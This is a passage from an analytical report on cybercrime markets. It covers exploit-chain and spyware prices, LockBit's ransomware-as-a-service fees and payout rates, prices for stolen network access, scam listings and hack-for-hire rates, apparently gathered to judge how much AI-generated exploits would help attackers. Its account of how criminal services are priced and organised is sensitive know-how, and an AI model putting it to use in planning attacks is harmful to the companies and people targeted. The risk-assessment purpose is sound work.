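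The $20 million was also for a full phone exploit chain. Prosecutors say Williams sold "components", and the public court papers don't identify the targets. A single piece of a chain would be worth much less than the whole, and some of the eight components may not have targeted phones.

Two of the contracts can be compared with offers from the same period, and neither price looks low. The first contract, for $240,000, exceeded the $200,000 maximum that Operation Zero was advertising before its September 2023 announcement. The court document describes the amount of the $2 million contract as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised that September. This is the only direct comparison between a contract and an offer in the case, though it may mean only that $2 million was within an advertised range.

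The theft makes the prices harder to interpret. A thief has no development costs to recover and can't openly invite rival bids, so he might accept less than an honest developer. But Zetter says it isn't clear that the buyer knew who "John Taylor" was or where he got the code. Williams told the FBI that the loss of just two of the tools cost Trenchant about $35 million. The court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zero Day. Those sums measure lost business, possibly from several customers, not what one buyer would pay for one tool.

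The compilation also credits Dellago and colleagues with a milder rule, that brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised maximums, but they tracked published maximums, which don't show what brokers paid. The Hacking Team emails allow a partial check. The company paid $80,500 for its Reader exploit, and Zerodium's first price list, published in November 2015, offered $80,000 for one. Toropov's exclusive price for a Flash exploit would have been around $120,000, while Zerodium offered $80,000 for one that also escaped the browser's isolation. These prices show that a buyer in those years could not count on paying a small fraction of the advertised price. They don't rule out low payouts to researchers, because they are the prices charged to customers.

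None of this makes the $20 million offer more believable, and the other firm's $20 million offer for phone exploits may not be independent of it. When the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, it also sanctioned that firm, under the name Advance Security Solutions, and accused the man who runs it of assisting Operation Zero's owner.

### Renting spyware by the victim

Many governments pay a company for spyware instead of buying exploits themselves. The spyware comes with the exploits needed to install it, and the company replaces them as they stop working. A price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, leaked to the New York Times in 2016. According to the compilation, NSO charged $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on the first ten iPhones or Android phones. Ten extra phones cost $150,000, twenty cost $250,000, fifty cost $500,000 and a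 hundred cost $800,000. The table shows the total price for different numbers of victims.

| Victims | Total price | Price per victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.15 million | $1.15 million |
| 3 | $1.15 million | $383,000 |
| 10 | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
| 20 | $1.3 million | $65,000 |
| 60 | $1.65 million | $27,500 |
| 110 | $1.95 million | $17,700 |

Someone who wanted to spy on three people would have had to pay NSO for ten. The $1.15 million price was still less than the $1.5 million Zerodium was offering for a single iPhone exploit chain in the same month, September 2016, and the customer didn't need a team to keep the exploits working. An eligible buyer could therefore spy on a handful of people for less than the price of a full chain. NSO's customers are governments, however, so other buyers would struggle to qualify.

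Known contracts were far larger than the price list suggests. The compilation records $32 million for the Mexican attorney general's first Pegasus contract in 2014, and $61 million for 31 Mexican contracts between 2011 and 2018, a total the Mexican government disclosed. It also records $55 million for Saudi Arabia in 2017, which Haaretz reported, citing anonymous sources. That is 28 times the listed price for 110 phones. Some contracts may have covered many more phones, several years of service or payments to middlemen.

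Intellexa, which sells the rival spyware Predator, asked €13.6 million for a system in a 2022 proposal, which doesn't show what any government paid. The compilation also cites Amnesty International's Security Lab for prices of about €9,000 per successful infection and €3 million for a feature that keeps the spyware on the phone. At €9,000 each, €13.6 million would cover about 1,500 infections, so the €9,000 is probably the price of an extra infection for a customer who already has the system, and an outsider probably couldn't buy just one at that price.

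### From the seller's payout to the buyer's price

Some brokers work on commission. Miller's friend took 10%. According to a Forbes article that the compilation cites, a broker known as the Grugq arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 in 2012 and kept 15%. The developer would have received $212,500, so on a commission sale the developer receives close to what the buyer pays.

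Resellers buy an exploit themselves and charge whatever their customers will pay. One firm told RAND that this can be several times a broker's listed price. Resellers also sell spyware. The compilation records a 2015 deal in which NSO charged a middleman $5.5 million for Pegasus and the middleman charged Ghana's communications regulator $8 million, 45% more.

But a customer can also pay less than the developer received, because a reseller can sell the same exploit many times. Suppose it pays a developer *W*, spends *M* on keeping the exploit working, and sells it to *n* customers at a price *P* each. Its profit is

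*nP − W − M*.

If a company pays a developer $1 million for an exploit, spends $200,000 on updates and finds four customers at $400,000 each, it makes $400,000, and each customer has paid less than half of what the developer got. Hacking Team could spread its costs in this way because it had about 70 government clients over its lifetime. It charged Egypt €58,000 in 2012 for access to its exploits.

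Buyers can't always tell whether an exploit will stay exclusive. The Treasury says Operation Zero resold some of Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user. The Department of Justice's sentencing release describes the firm as openly advertising itself as a reseller to various customers. Williams discovered that a broker in South Korea was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, and he later sold them at least one more tool.

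Buyers also pay for upkeep. Hacking Team found that its $80,500 Reader exploit didn't work on 64-bit Windows 8.1, and the developer wanted another $30,000 to make it work there. An attacker who buys an exploit without support may find that the next software update disables it.

### DarkSword and its later users

Several attackers can use the same exploit chain while it still works. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes an iPhone chain that uses six vulnerabilities to take over phones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. The victim has to open a web page, so it isn't a zero-click chain. In November 2025, a group Google calls UNC6748 used it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site. The same month, Google saw it in Turkey in activity linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware company, and in January 2026 another PARS Defense customer used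 it in Malaysia. A suspected Russian espionage group, UNC6353, planted it on Ukrainian websites from at least December 2025.

The copies differed in quality. PARS Defense encrypted its exploits on the way to the victim and chose the right one for each iOS version. UNC6748's first updates contained mistakes, and one did not account for iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google concluded that this update may have been written months before UNC6748 obtained or deployed it. UNC6353 started later, but its copy did not support iOS 18.7, and it left programmers' comments and full debugging records in its spyware.

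The state of these copies suggests that some users got DarkSword second-hand, and they may have paid much less than its first buyer. This is an inference, because the copies don't show what anyone paid. PARS Defense could have charged its customers a high price for a well-maintained version, and a group with a poor copy might have overpaid or stolen it. Still, there are good reasons to expect a discount, since a late buyer doesn't get exclusivity and each patch reduces the number of phones the chain can reach. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed most of them before iOS 26.3, which patched the last one. By the time of the later Ukrainian attacks, much of what UNC6353 had was N-days, which were still useful against people who hadn't updated their phones.

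## What do ransomware kits, stolen access and other crime services cost?

Criminals who attack companies usually don't need a zero-day. They can rent ransomware, buy access to a network that someone else has already broken into, and pay others to move the money. Most of these cost between ten dollars and a few thousand dollars. The best ransomware costs far more to buy, but an attacker can often use it for almost nothing upfront, because its maker takes a share of the ransom later.

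### Who pays whom in a ransomware attack

In *ransomware-as-a-service* (RaaS), an operator writes the ransomware and runs its servers. Attackers called affiliates use it against victims and pay the operator a fee or a share of the ransom. The best evidence on how such a business works comes from LockBit, a group that has rented out ransomware since about 2019. Police seized its servers in February 2024 in Operation Cronos. LockBit reopened, and in May 2025 an intruder published the database behind the website its new affiliates used. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas* (Gray, Manatova and colleagues) matched the database against Bitcoin's public record of payments to work out how the money moved.

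| Role | Work | Who pays, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Access seller | Breaks into a network and sells the way in | The affiliate, before the attack |
| Operator | Writes the ransomware and keeps the decryption tool | The affiliate, on joining and again after each ransom |
| Affiliate | Spreads through the network, steals files and scrambles them | The victim, if anyone |
| Negotiator | Agrees the ransom with the victim | At LockBit, affiliates usually did this themselves |
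| Launderer | Turns cryptocurrency into spendable money | Whoever holds the ransom, as a percentage of it |

The access seller, known as an *initial access broker*, gets paid first and carries the least risk. Buyer and seller often use an escrow service, which holds the money until the buyer confirms that the goods work. Dmitry Streltsov, an analyst at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, puts the usual escrow commission at about 4%.

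Everyone else is paid only after the victim pays. In most RaaS groups, the victim pays the operator, who passes on the affiliate's share. With LockBit, the victim paid the affiliate, who sent LockBit 20% within 24 hours. LockBit's administrator joined the chat and handed over the decryption tool only after receiving that share. Because the affiliate never held the tool, LockBit could let strangers collect the money first. An affiliate who kept the whole ransom would have left the victim with useless files and could not have kept doing so for long.

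Specialists also do some of the work between these steps. VicOne's *LockBit Ransomware Group Data Leak* describes a separate group at LockBit that worked out what stolen files were worth. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025), in *Inside LockBit*, traced 19 Bitcoin addresses linked to ransoms and found that most of the money ended up at two very busy addresses, which appear to belong to cryptocurrency exchanges.

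### What LockBit charged

LockBit charged new affiliates $777 to join and took 20% of each ransom. Gray and colleagues report no monthly fee. LockBit's leader called the $777 "symbolic" in an interview quoted by the security firm Searchlight Cyber, and the payments that Gray and colleagues could see support that description, with $9,449 in joining fees compared with $466,143 in commissions. The joining fee may also have been negotiable, since only 10 of the 43 affiliates who registered with a Bitcoin address had visibly paid it, though the others could have paid in a way the researchers couldn't see.

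The evidence for the 20% share is stronger. TRM Labs' *LockBit Leak Provides Insight into Ransomware-as-a-Service (RaaS) Enterprise* found the same split in blockchain data, as did an earlier analysis of LockBit payments described in Cable, Gray and McCoy's *Showing the Receipts* (2024).

Other groups have charged more to join. Streltsov studied criminal advertisements from 2023 to September 2024 and found entry fees from $5,000 to one bitcoin, then worth about $96,000. The operators took 10–30% of each ransom. Established groups also want newcomers to have a reputation, which money alone doesn't buy. Operators sometimes took a larger share in the past. The group GandCrab took 40%, or 30% from its major partners, according to Deloitte's *Black-market ecosystem* (2018).

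LockBit was so cheap because it had trouble finding good affiliates. According to the security company Trellix, it let anyone register automatically. Castaño and colleagues found that 62 of the 75 accounts were tagged "newbie". Most of them earned nothing. The table compares them with the affiliates the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) counted after seizing LockBit's older system.

| Affiliates who | 2022 to early 2024 (NCA) | December 2024 to April 2025 (leak) |
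|---|---|---|
| had an account | 194 | 75 |
| built ransomware for an attack | 148 | 54 |
| negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

The NCA's figures of 148, 119 and 80 count LockBit's affiliates, but Gray and colleagues read them as numbers of attacks and victims. They conclude that 54% of LockBit's victims used to pay and that the rate then fell 4.7-fold, to 11.5%. That can't be right, because LockBit's own website named 1,876 victims in the earlier period. The share of affiliates who earned anything fell about threefold, and part of that fall could be because the newer affiliates had only four months to collect a ransom.

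The leak also covers only LockBit's entry-level system. LockBit's leader said that affiliates who proved themselves would get a better one, so experienced attackers may have made good money that the leak doesn't show. LockBit has since recovered somewhat. Arete's *LockBit 5.0* reports that the group claimed more than 100 victims on a new website it announced in December 2025.

### How a share of the ransom replaces cash

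Suppose an attacker has $5,000 and wants to use first-rate ransomware. Streltsov found ransomware for sale at a median price of $7,500 and a maximum of $320,000. Prices were this high mostly because sellers were offering the source code itself. If the kit this attacker wants costs $100,000, the attacker can't afford it and can't get a bank loan to buy it.

An operator with LockBit's terms will supply a similar kit for $777 plus a 20% commission on any ransom. If access to a company's network costs another $1,000, the attacker has spent $1,777. Coveware's *Why zero-day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) gives the median ransom payment in the last quarter of 2025 as $325,000. If this victim pays that much, the operator gets $65,000 and the attacker keeps $260,000. If the victim refuses, the attacker loses the $1,777 and the operator gets no commission, so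 it has supplied a $100,000 tool for $777.

This loan is expensive for anyone who succeeds often. Let *p* be the chance that a victim pays, *R* the ransom and *s* the operator's share. The expected commission on each attack is

*psR*.

In the leaked data, 18 of 118 victims paid, or about 15%. With a ransom of $325,000 and a share of 20%, the commission averages $9,750 per attack. Renting is therefore cheaper than buying the kit for $100,000 if the attacker carries out ten attacks or fewer. Buying is cheaper beyond that, so a successful gang may want its own ransomware, but someone with $5,000 can only rent.

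LockBit's newcomers mostly received much smaller sums. Eighteen of their victims paid a total of $2.46 million, but about $2.1 million of that came from one victim. The other 17 paid an average of roughly $21,000. Excluding the largest payment but including the many victims who paid nothing, the average was about $3,000 per victim, of which the affiliate's 80% share was $2,400. An affiliate who had paid $1,000 for access to each victim would have made very little.

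LockBit earned more at its peak. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites Wikipedia's figures of about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023 and $91 million in ransoms. That averages about $53,000 per attack, including those that brought in nothing.

A threat-actor profile that lists only the attacker's cash misses all this. Someone with $5,000 can't buy a $100,000 kit but may already be able to use one. They then need a way into a network and enough skill to do something there.

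### What stolen access costs

Stolen access to a network can be cheap, but estimates of its average price in 2025 differ by a factor of nearly 170. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* covers the security company Rapid7's study of three criminal forums in the second half of 2024. The average asking price was just over $2,700, and 39% of the offers were between $500 and $1,000. A year later, Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) put the average at $113,275. But the training organisation SANS, citing the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, puts the average offer in 2025 at about $671 and says prices are falling.

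| Source | Sample | Asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Streltsov | 40 forums, markets and channels, 2023 to September 2024 | 62% below $1,000 |
| Infosecurity Magazine | three forums, July to December 2024 | average just over $2,700 |
| Rapid7 | five forums, July to December 2025 | average $113,275 |
| Rapid7, one of those five forums | 208 discussion threads | average almost $6,400 |
| SANS | all of 2025, from Chainalysis | average about $671 |

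Most of the jump in Rapid7's average comes from one forum that it hadn't studied the year before, which had 221 of the 530 threads. If Rapid7 averaged over all the threads and the smaller forums' prices were modest, sellers on that forum must have been asking around $260,000 each on average. Rapid7 describes it as fairly open to newcomers, with low- to mid-tier access for sale, so it is an odd place to find the market's highest prices. A few listings with absurdly high prices could explain the average. For example, nine listings at $700 and one at $1 million average about $100,000.

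The median is a better guide to the price of a typical listing, because a few extreme prices barely move it. Rapid7 doesn't give one for 2025. Streltsov doesn't either, but if 62% of the advertisements asked for less than $1,000, the median was below $1,000. Another 7% asked for tens of thousands of dollars.

The forum average of $6,400 looks more believable, but two sellers posted nearly 79% of that forum's 208 threads, so they set most of the prices behind it.

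Sellers set prices mainly by the victim's annual revenue, according to the security firm ZeroFox, because a richer company can pay a larger ransom. The victim's country and industry come next, along with how much control the buyer gets. A *domain user* account gives the buyer an ordinary employee's access, while a *domain administrator* account gives control of the company's whole network. In Rapid7's latest sample, 43% of the accounts were domain users and 32% domain administrators. An administrator's account should cost more because it saves the buyer the work of gaining control from inside, but neither firm says how much more.

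A victim's revenue doesn't fully explain the price of access. On one forum, the average revenue that sellers claimed for their victims fell from $314 million to $58 million in a year, while the average price rose sixfold. Sellers look up the revenue themselves and have an incentive to exaggerate it. For the typical victim, though, access costs so little compared with a ransom that even a large error in the revenue figure hardly affects whether an attack is worthwhile.

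### Stolen passwords, phishing and old exploits

An attacker who doesn't buy access can try to get it with an *infostealer*, malware that collects passwords from infected computers. Streltsov found infostealers from $20, with a median price of $400. Malware sellers mostly charge by the week, month, quarter or year, so $400 may cover anything from a week to a year. Programs that give the attacker continuing remote control of a computer had a median price of $1,500. Services that disguise malware from antivirus software started at $10.

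Phishing, which uses fake login pages to collect passwords, is cheaper still. Deloitte estimated in 2018 that a phishing kit (a ready-made set of these pages), hosting and a way to lure victims together cost $494 a month on average, with a range from $28 to $1,601. Today's kits often have to get around login codes sent to a phone, so the 2018 prices may be for a different product.

N-day exploits, which target flaws that are already public, have no reliable list price. Streltsov found that they made up a quarter of exploit advertisements, but he gives no separate price for them. In late 2025, Rapid7 saw someone offering an exploit for a flaw in Oracle's business software that an extortion gang had earlier used as a zero-day. Security researchers often publish working demonstrations of public flaws for free, so a buyer who waits may pay nothing.

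Instructions have also leaked. A LockBit affiliate once asked $10,000 for a manual on breaking into companies. In 2021, an angry affiliate of another gang, Conti, published the gang's training guides for free, including attacks on well-known flaws.

### Pricing a whole attack

Several firms have tried to total these prices. Deloitte took the going rate for each tool and service, worked out which ones a given kind of crime needs, and added them up. It estimated that a ransomware campaign costs $391 to $2,625 a month, with an average of $1,044. In its press release, Deloitte (2018) advertised that criminals can mount an attack for as little as $34 a month.

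In this estimate, the attacker sends ransomware to as many people as possible, usually by spam, and hopes some open it, rather than targeting one chosen company. Deloitte left out the attacker's time and common costs such as hiding one's internet address. It chose popular sellers with clear prices and good reputations, and acknowledged that its sample wasn't statistically significant. It also spread the price of anything bought outright over a year, so a $1,500 ransomware kit counts as $125 a month, although the buyer needs all $1,500 on the first day. Spreading the price makes sense for comparing businesses but is misleading for working out what an attacker with $500 can do.

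Positive Technologies' *Cyberattacks cost victims more than quadruple the amount hackers pay* covered more ambitious attackers. It estimated that a full set of tools for Silence, a gang that stole from financial institutions, could cost $55,000 to begin with. Once inside a network, half of the groups in the study used ordinary administration tools and commercial software for testing network defences to look for vulnerable systems. The commercial software cost $8,000 to $40,000.

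Streltsov later estimated that a beginner starting with nothing could spend $20,000 on servers, malware, ways to disguise the malware, access to a victim's network and advice from more experienced criminals. He subtracted that $20,000 and the operator's share from $170,000, Coveware's median ransom for mid-2024, which left a profit of $100,000 to $130,000.

That profit assumes that the victim pays. In the LockBit leak, only 15% of victims did. At that rate, a beginner who keeps 80% of a $170,000 ransom can expect about $21,000 per victim, which barely covers the $20,000 cost. A second attack should cost less, because some of the tools could be reused. But Streltsov's beginner would probably ask for smaller ransoms than the gangs in Coveware's figures, and might not get into the network at all.

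| Estimate | What the money covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2018 | one month of phishing | $28–1,601 |
| Deloitte, 2018 | one month of sending out ransomware | $391–2,625 |
| Streltsov, data to 2024 | a beginner's first ransomware attack on a company | about $20,000 |
| Positive Technologies, about 2019 | tools for a gang that robs banks | up to $55,000 |

www1.ru's *How the Cybersecurity Market is Developing in Russia* (2025) gives a much lower figure for attacks on companies. It reports a study in which a million roubles, roughly $12,000, was enough to break into three companies out of five. The study also rated 67% of the attacks as simple. Breaking in is only part of a ransomware attack, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict Streltsov's $20,000.

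These firms sell defences, so they gain when attacks look cheap and profitable. Deloitte's study came from its cyber risk advisory business. Positive Technologies is listed on the Moscow Exchange, as Economy Middle East's *Dark web cybercrime marketplace* notes, and the United States sanctioned it in 2021 for supporting Russian intelligence agencies. It can read Russian-language forums more easily than most Western firms, but outsiders can't easily check its work. None of this makes the estimates wrong, but the $34 figure calls for the most caution because it describes the cheapest possible crime and appeared in a press release.

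### Goods that may not exist

All the estimates above rely on advertisements, which may be false. Herley and Florêncio, two Microsoft researchers, based a general objection on this in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), which discusses open chat channels where people offered stolen card numbers and bank logins for a tiny fraction of their apparent value. A thief who could easily empty a $2,000 account wouldn't sell the login for a few dollars. Either the money is much harder to get out than it looks, or the login is fake.

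Cheats thrive in such places because buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones and can't complain to the police. Buyers protect themselves by offering less, which drives away sellers with valuable goods and leaves the cheats. Herley and Florêncio compared the cheats' takings to a tax on every deal. If half the sellers are cheats, a buyer pays $2,000 on average to get one $1,000 item that works. Serious criminals avoid this tax by dealing with partners they know, so outsiders see mainly the worst part of the trade.

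Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes an April 2026 listing in which a seller claimed to have a full exploit chain for iPhones running iOS 26.4.1 that worked 95% of the time. The seller asked $17,000 for exclusive rights, or $900 to $3,000 for non-exclusive rights. Crowdfense was offering at least $5 million for an iPhone zero-click chain, nearly 300 times the seller's exclusive price.

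A seller might accept less because the exploit was stolen, because it needed a tap from the victim, or because the seller didn't know how to approach a broker. Those reasons would have to be extremely strong to justify a discount of more than 99%. A buyer who could resell a genuine chain for $5 million would make money on average by paying $17,000, even if there were only one chance in 290 that it was real. Nobody seems to have thought the odds were even that good, or the first broker who saw the exploit would have bought it. Deloitte judged that perhaps half or more of the zero-days advertised on criminal forums weren't credible, and the proportion must be far higher for iPhone exploits at this price.

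An AI model that could produce an exploit chain for taking control of a current iPhone would give criminals something they can hardly ever buy. An assessor who took the listing at face value would think criminals could already buy this for $17,000, and would therefore judge the model almost harmless.

The objection is weaker for forums that control who can trade. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, collected data from a Russian-language forum that screens its members. Exploits there cost at least as much as software makers paid for flaws through their bounty programmes, so the prices were not suspiciously low. Allodi also found that flaws with more trading activity on the forum were more likely to be used in real attacks, which would be hard to explain if the exploits were fake.

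*Plug and Prey?* (Van Wegberg et al., 2018) studied sales instead of advertisements, using buyers' feedback to estimate how much each seller had sold on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. It found trade in most of the parts that a cybercriminal needs, worth at least $15 million in all. If every seller were a cheat, the markets could not have sustained that much trade for six years, although buyers can leave good feedback before discovering that the goods are poor, and sellers can write their own.

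But $15 million over six years is also very little. Services for turning stolen data into cash made up the largest part, and many other parts of an attack had few offers and modest sales. A criminal could buy some of the pieces on these markets but would have had to make or find the rest. Van Wegberg and colleagues didn't cover private deals or the closed forums where ransomware gangs recruit, so the whole trade was larger, but it may not have been easier for a stranger to use.

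How far to trust an asking price therefore depends on the product. A buyer can test a stolen login in a minute while an escrow service holds the money, or rent an infostealer for a week to see whether it collects anything. Many sellers offer the same thing, so a cheat gains little and an honest seller can't charge much more than the others. Asking prices of a few hundred dollars for these goods are probably about right. An anonymous seller's asking price for a zero-day is much less reliable, because there may be no other seller's price to compare it with and, as Miller found, letting a buyer test the exploit can mean giving away the secret.

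Even a genuine product may be of little use to its buyer. LockBit's ransomware worked, and it cost about $777 to get started, but only 156 of the 1,183 copies that affiliates built went on to infect a victim. Infecting a victim required skills that LockBit didn't rent out.

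## What does it cost to hire people to break in?

Most of LockBit's newcomers could rent ransomware but earned nothing from it. An attacker who lacks the skill to break in can pay someone who has it, a trade known as *hack-for-hire*. The buyer may pay a fee for each hacked account, a contract price for each target, or a monthly wage. A fourth price comes from *penetration testers*, who charge clients to attack their systems with permission. Their rates show what similar skill earns legally.

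### A fee per account

The best evidence on account hacking comes from *Hack for Hire* (2019), an experiment in which Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into Gmail accounts. The researchers invented the victims, with Google's permission, and gave each one a website, a Facebook page, a fictional associate such as a spouse or co-worker, and a mailbox full of altered emails from the energy company Enron. Logging in required a password and a code sent by text message, and the researchers could see every attempt in Google's records.

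They tried to hire the services for 34 jobs in all, using a new buyer's identity each time. Most of the services were useless.

| What the service did | Number of services |
|---|---|
| Never replied | 10 |
| Replied but turned the job down | 9 |
| Appeared to be a scam | 3 |
| Attacked the decoy | 5 |

One of the scams was a web page with a loading bar. When the bar reached 100%, the site claimed to have captured the password and asked for money to decrypt it, but Google's records contained no login attempts. Another service demanded full payment in advance, then a second payment to intercept the login code, and then stopped answering.

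Four of the five real services used phishing, and the fifth sent malware that didn't work. They sent an average of about ten messages per victim, over periods of 1 to 25 days. Five of their nine attempts succeeded, but that isn't a success rate for real victims, because the researchers chose when the decoy would click a link and hand over a code.

| Successful job | Advertised price | Final price |
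|---|---|---|
| Service A, first job | $230 | $307 |
| Service A, third job | $460 | $460 |
| Service B, second job | $383 | $383 |
| Service C, first job | $92 | $100 |
| Service E, first job | $123 | $383 |

The five jobs cost $1,633 in total, 27% more than the advertised $1,288, with a median of $383. Service C, the cheapest, delivered only a password, took more money to get past the login code, and then stopped replying.

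These services didn't charge for failed attempts, so their fees for successful jobs also had to cover the time spent on failures. Stronger defences therefore raise the price. Service A's fee for a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018, while its fee for an account with the Russian provider Mail.ru hardly changed. Mirian's later article, also called *Hack for Hire*, reports that two services nearly doubled their Gmail prices after Google strengthened its login checks, though this may have been a coincidence. All of these prices are at least seven years old, so they are a poor guide to what a Gmail account costs in 2026.

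### A contract per target

In February 2024, someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for police forces and intelligence agencies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*, one document lists targets and what i-Soon earned from hacking them. The best-known entry is $55,000 for data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy. Dark Reading's *iSoon Contractor Helps the PRC Hack Foreign Governments, Companies* also reports a smaller job against Vietnam's traffic police and, citing the New York Times, a much larger sum for personal information from social media.

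Other prices come from Taipei Times (2024), which describes a police contract, and Defense One (2024), which reports i-Soon's rates for monitoring email addresses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* of i-Soon employees and Chinese police officers gives a price per hacked inbox, but no court has tested the indictment's allegations.

| What i-Soon sold | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
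| Access to a website of Vietnam's traffic police | $15,000 | Dark Reading |
| Contract with police in Hebei Province | $39,659 | Taipei Times |
| Data from Vietnam's Ministry of Economy | $55,000 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| One hacked email inbox | $10,000–75,000 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Monitoring an email address for a year | $125,000 | Defense One |
| Personal information from social media | up to $278,000 | Dark Reading |

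Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told The Record that $55,000 was "pretty damn cheap". He thought the price reflected the number of buyers, the supply of hackers and the ministry's weak security.

Another possible explanation is that i-Soon stole the Vietnamese data before it had a buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) alleges that Chinese contractors often broke into systems first and looked for a buyer afterwards. A contractor that has already paid for a break-in may accept any price that is better than nothing, and it can offer the same data to another bureau. If so, $55,000 was the price of files i-Soon already had. A customer who wanted data from a ministry i-Soon had never broken into might have paid much more, or received nothing.

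The Chinese state also supplied some inputs. Taipei Times reports that the Ministry of Public Security gave companies demonstrations of zero-days. HarfangLab's *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* reports that i-Soon could not turn these into reliable exploits, so its managers planned to wait until working versions had spread. A private gang would have to pay for such help, if it could get any.

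i-Soon's lowest price for an inbox was 26 times the $383 median in the Gmail experiment, although both relied mainly on phishing. Some of i-Soon's targets were probably harder to fool, and its employees had to chat with a victim before sending a link. But the customers were also government bureaus, which could pay more than a jealous spouse, and winning their business cost money. i-Soon paid tens of thousands of yuan to a man who landed the Hebei contract, which was worth 285,000 yuan. If that means at least 20,000 yuan, he got 7% or more.

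The inbox price probably didn't apply to bulk sales. The indictment alleges that i-Soon got into about 200 email accounts at an American religious organisation and tried to sell access to them. At the stated rates, access to all 200 would have cost between $2 million and $15 million. The $125,000 monitoring fee may have been the price of using software, sold by i-Soon, that kept collecting a victim's new messages.

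The leaked files are probably genuine. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon*, written soon after the leak, left the question open, but HarfangLab later found that nobody in the field disputed their authenticity. HarfangLab still warned that many of the files were sales documents, which may contain exaggerated claims, and that someone could have altered individual files without leaving a trace.

### Private clients and their go-betweens

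Hack-for-hire firms also work for private clients. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* covers Rebsec, an Indian firm that described its services on its website, and Void Balaur, a Russian operation that attacked charities, politicians across Europe and a prominent anti-corruption journalist. Some of Void Balaur's other victims appeared to be ordinary people in Russia and nearby countries, which suggests that some customers had personal reasons.

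A client may never deal with the hacker. Private investigators often act as go-betweens, according to TechRepublic's *The business of hackers-for-hire threat actors*, and the hacking firm may pass the work to a freelancer. The investigator and the firm each take a cut. If the investigator keeps a third of a $10,000 fee and the firm keeps a third of the rest, the freelancer gets $4,444. A leaked invoice from the investigator would then show more than twice what the freelancer's bank statement shows for the same break-in.

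### A monthly wage

An organisation with regular work can put hackers on its payroll. Many of i-Soon's hackers appear to have earned about $1,000 a month, according to CPO Magazine. At that wage, the $55,000 for the Vietnamese data would have paid one hacker for more than four and a half years.

Wages are only part of what the employer spends. i-Soon also had to pay for servers, offices, sales staff and introductions, and for hacks that failed or that it couldn't sell. HarfangLab puts i-Soon's staff at roughly 70, including three penetration teams and a research team, while according to the indictment it had more than 100 employees at times. Somebody outside China couldn't get the same workforce just by offering $1,000 a month, because i-Soon's employees also had an office, a steady job and customers in the police.

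Chats leaked in 2022 showed that the ransomware gang Conti also had salaried staff, whereas an affiliate earns a share of each ransom. A salary moves the risk to the employer, who owes it even if every victim refuses to pay a ransom. A gang with little cash will therefore prefer to offer shares, and a worker who doubts that victims will pay will prefer a salary.

### The legal price

Suppose a penetration tester charges $1,500 a day, the same invented rate used earlier for an exploit developer. A five-day week then costs $7,500. A client that wants a more realistic test can hire a *red team*, which imitates a real attacker and tries to reach a goal without being noticed. A red team of three working for four weeks at this rate would cost $90,000, much more than i-Soon received for the Vietnamese data.

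Hiring testers to commit a crime could cost more than $90,000, because they would want compensation for the risk of prison and a ruined career. If a four-week job carried a 2% chance of a punishment the tester considered as bad as losing $500,000, the expected loss would be $10,000. Adding that to the fee would raise the weekly price from $7,500 to $10,000. Many testers would refuse at any price.

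Hackers in countries with low wages may also accept far less than the legal rate, and those whose government tolerates their work need little extra pay for the risk. The Justice Department describes China as a safe haven for the hackers it hires, and the ten defendants in the i-Soon case were still at large when the department announced the charges. They still took some risk, since the indictment alleges that i-Soon employees knew they could face American sanctions and criminal charges.

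Legal penetration testing also involves different work from criminal hacking. According to the indictment, i-Soon called its hacking "penetration testing" in its own documents, but a real tester has to avoid damaging the client's systems and write up the results. The client usually wants to know about as many weaknesses as possible, while a thief can stop looking after finding one that works. Legal rates are more useful for comparing AI agents with human testers, since both can attack the same system with permission.

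### Dollars per skilled week

To compare these prices, one can divide each by the amount of labour it buys. One skilled week is a week of full-time work by one capable person, so

*dollars per skilled week = price / (people × weeks)*.

For a wage this is easy. i-Soon's $1,000 a month comes to $12,000 a year, or $231 a week.

The buyer of a contracted hack rarely knows how many people worked on it. If three hackers had spent four weeks on the Vietnamese ministry, the price would be $4,583 per week of skilled work. If five had spent 12 weeks, it would be $917. i-Soon's revenue gives a rough check. According to the indictment, the company took in tens of millions of dollars in 2021. If it took in $20 million and had 100 employees, customers paid about $3,800 for each employee's week. But i-Soon also sold software, and many of its employees weren't hackers.

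Account hackers charge for success, so their failures count as well. Google found that the three services able to log in to the decoys had targeted 372 accounts in seven months of 2018. It counted only victims whose password the attackers had tried to use. In 68% of cases Google demanded a code sent by text message, and the attackers could supply one for 34% of accounts. Another 19% of cases required the victim's phone number, which they got right 52% of the time. Together, that is

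*0.68 × 0.34 + 0.19 × 0.52 = 0.33*,

or about a third, leaving out the 13% of cases with other checks. If a third of the 372 attacks succeeded at $383 each, the three services earned about $47,000 from Gmail in 30 weeks, or a little over $500 a week each. If each service spent half of one person's week on these jobs, it earned about $1,000 per skilled week. Mirian and colleagues suspected that account hacking was a "side hustle" for these people, and such a small income fits that.

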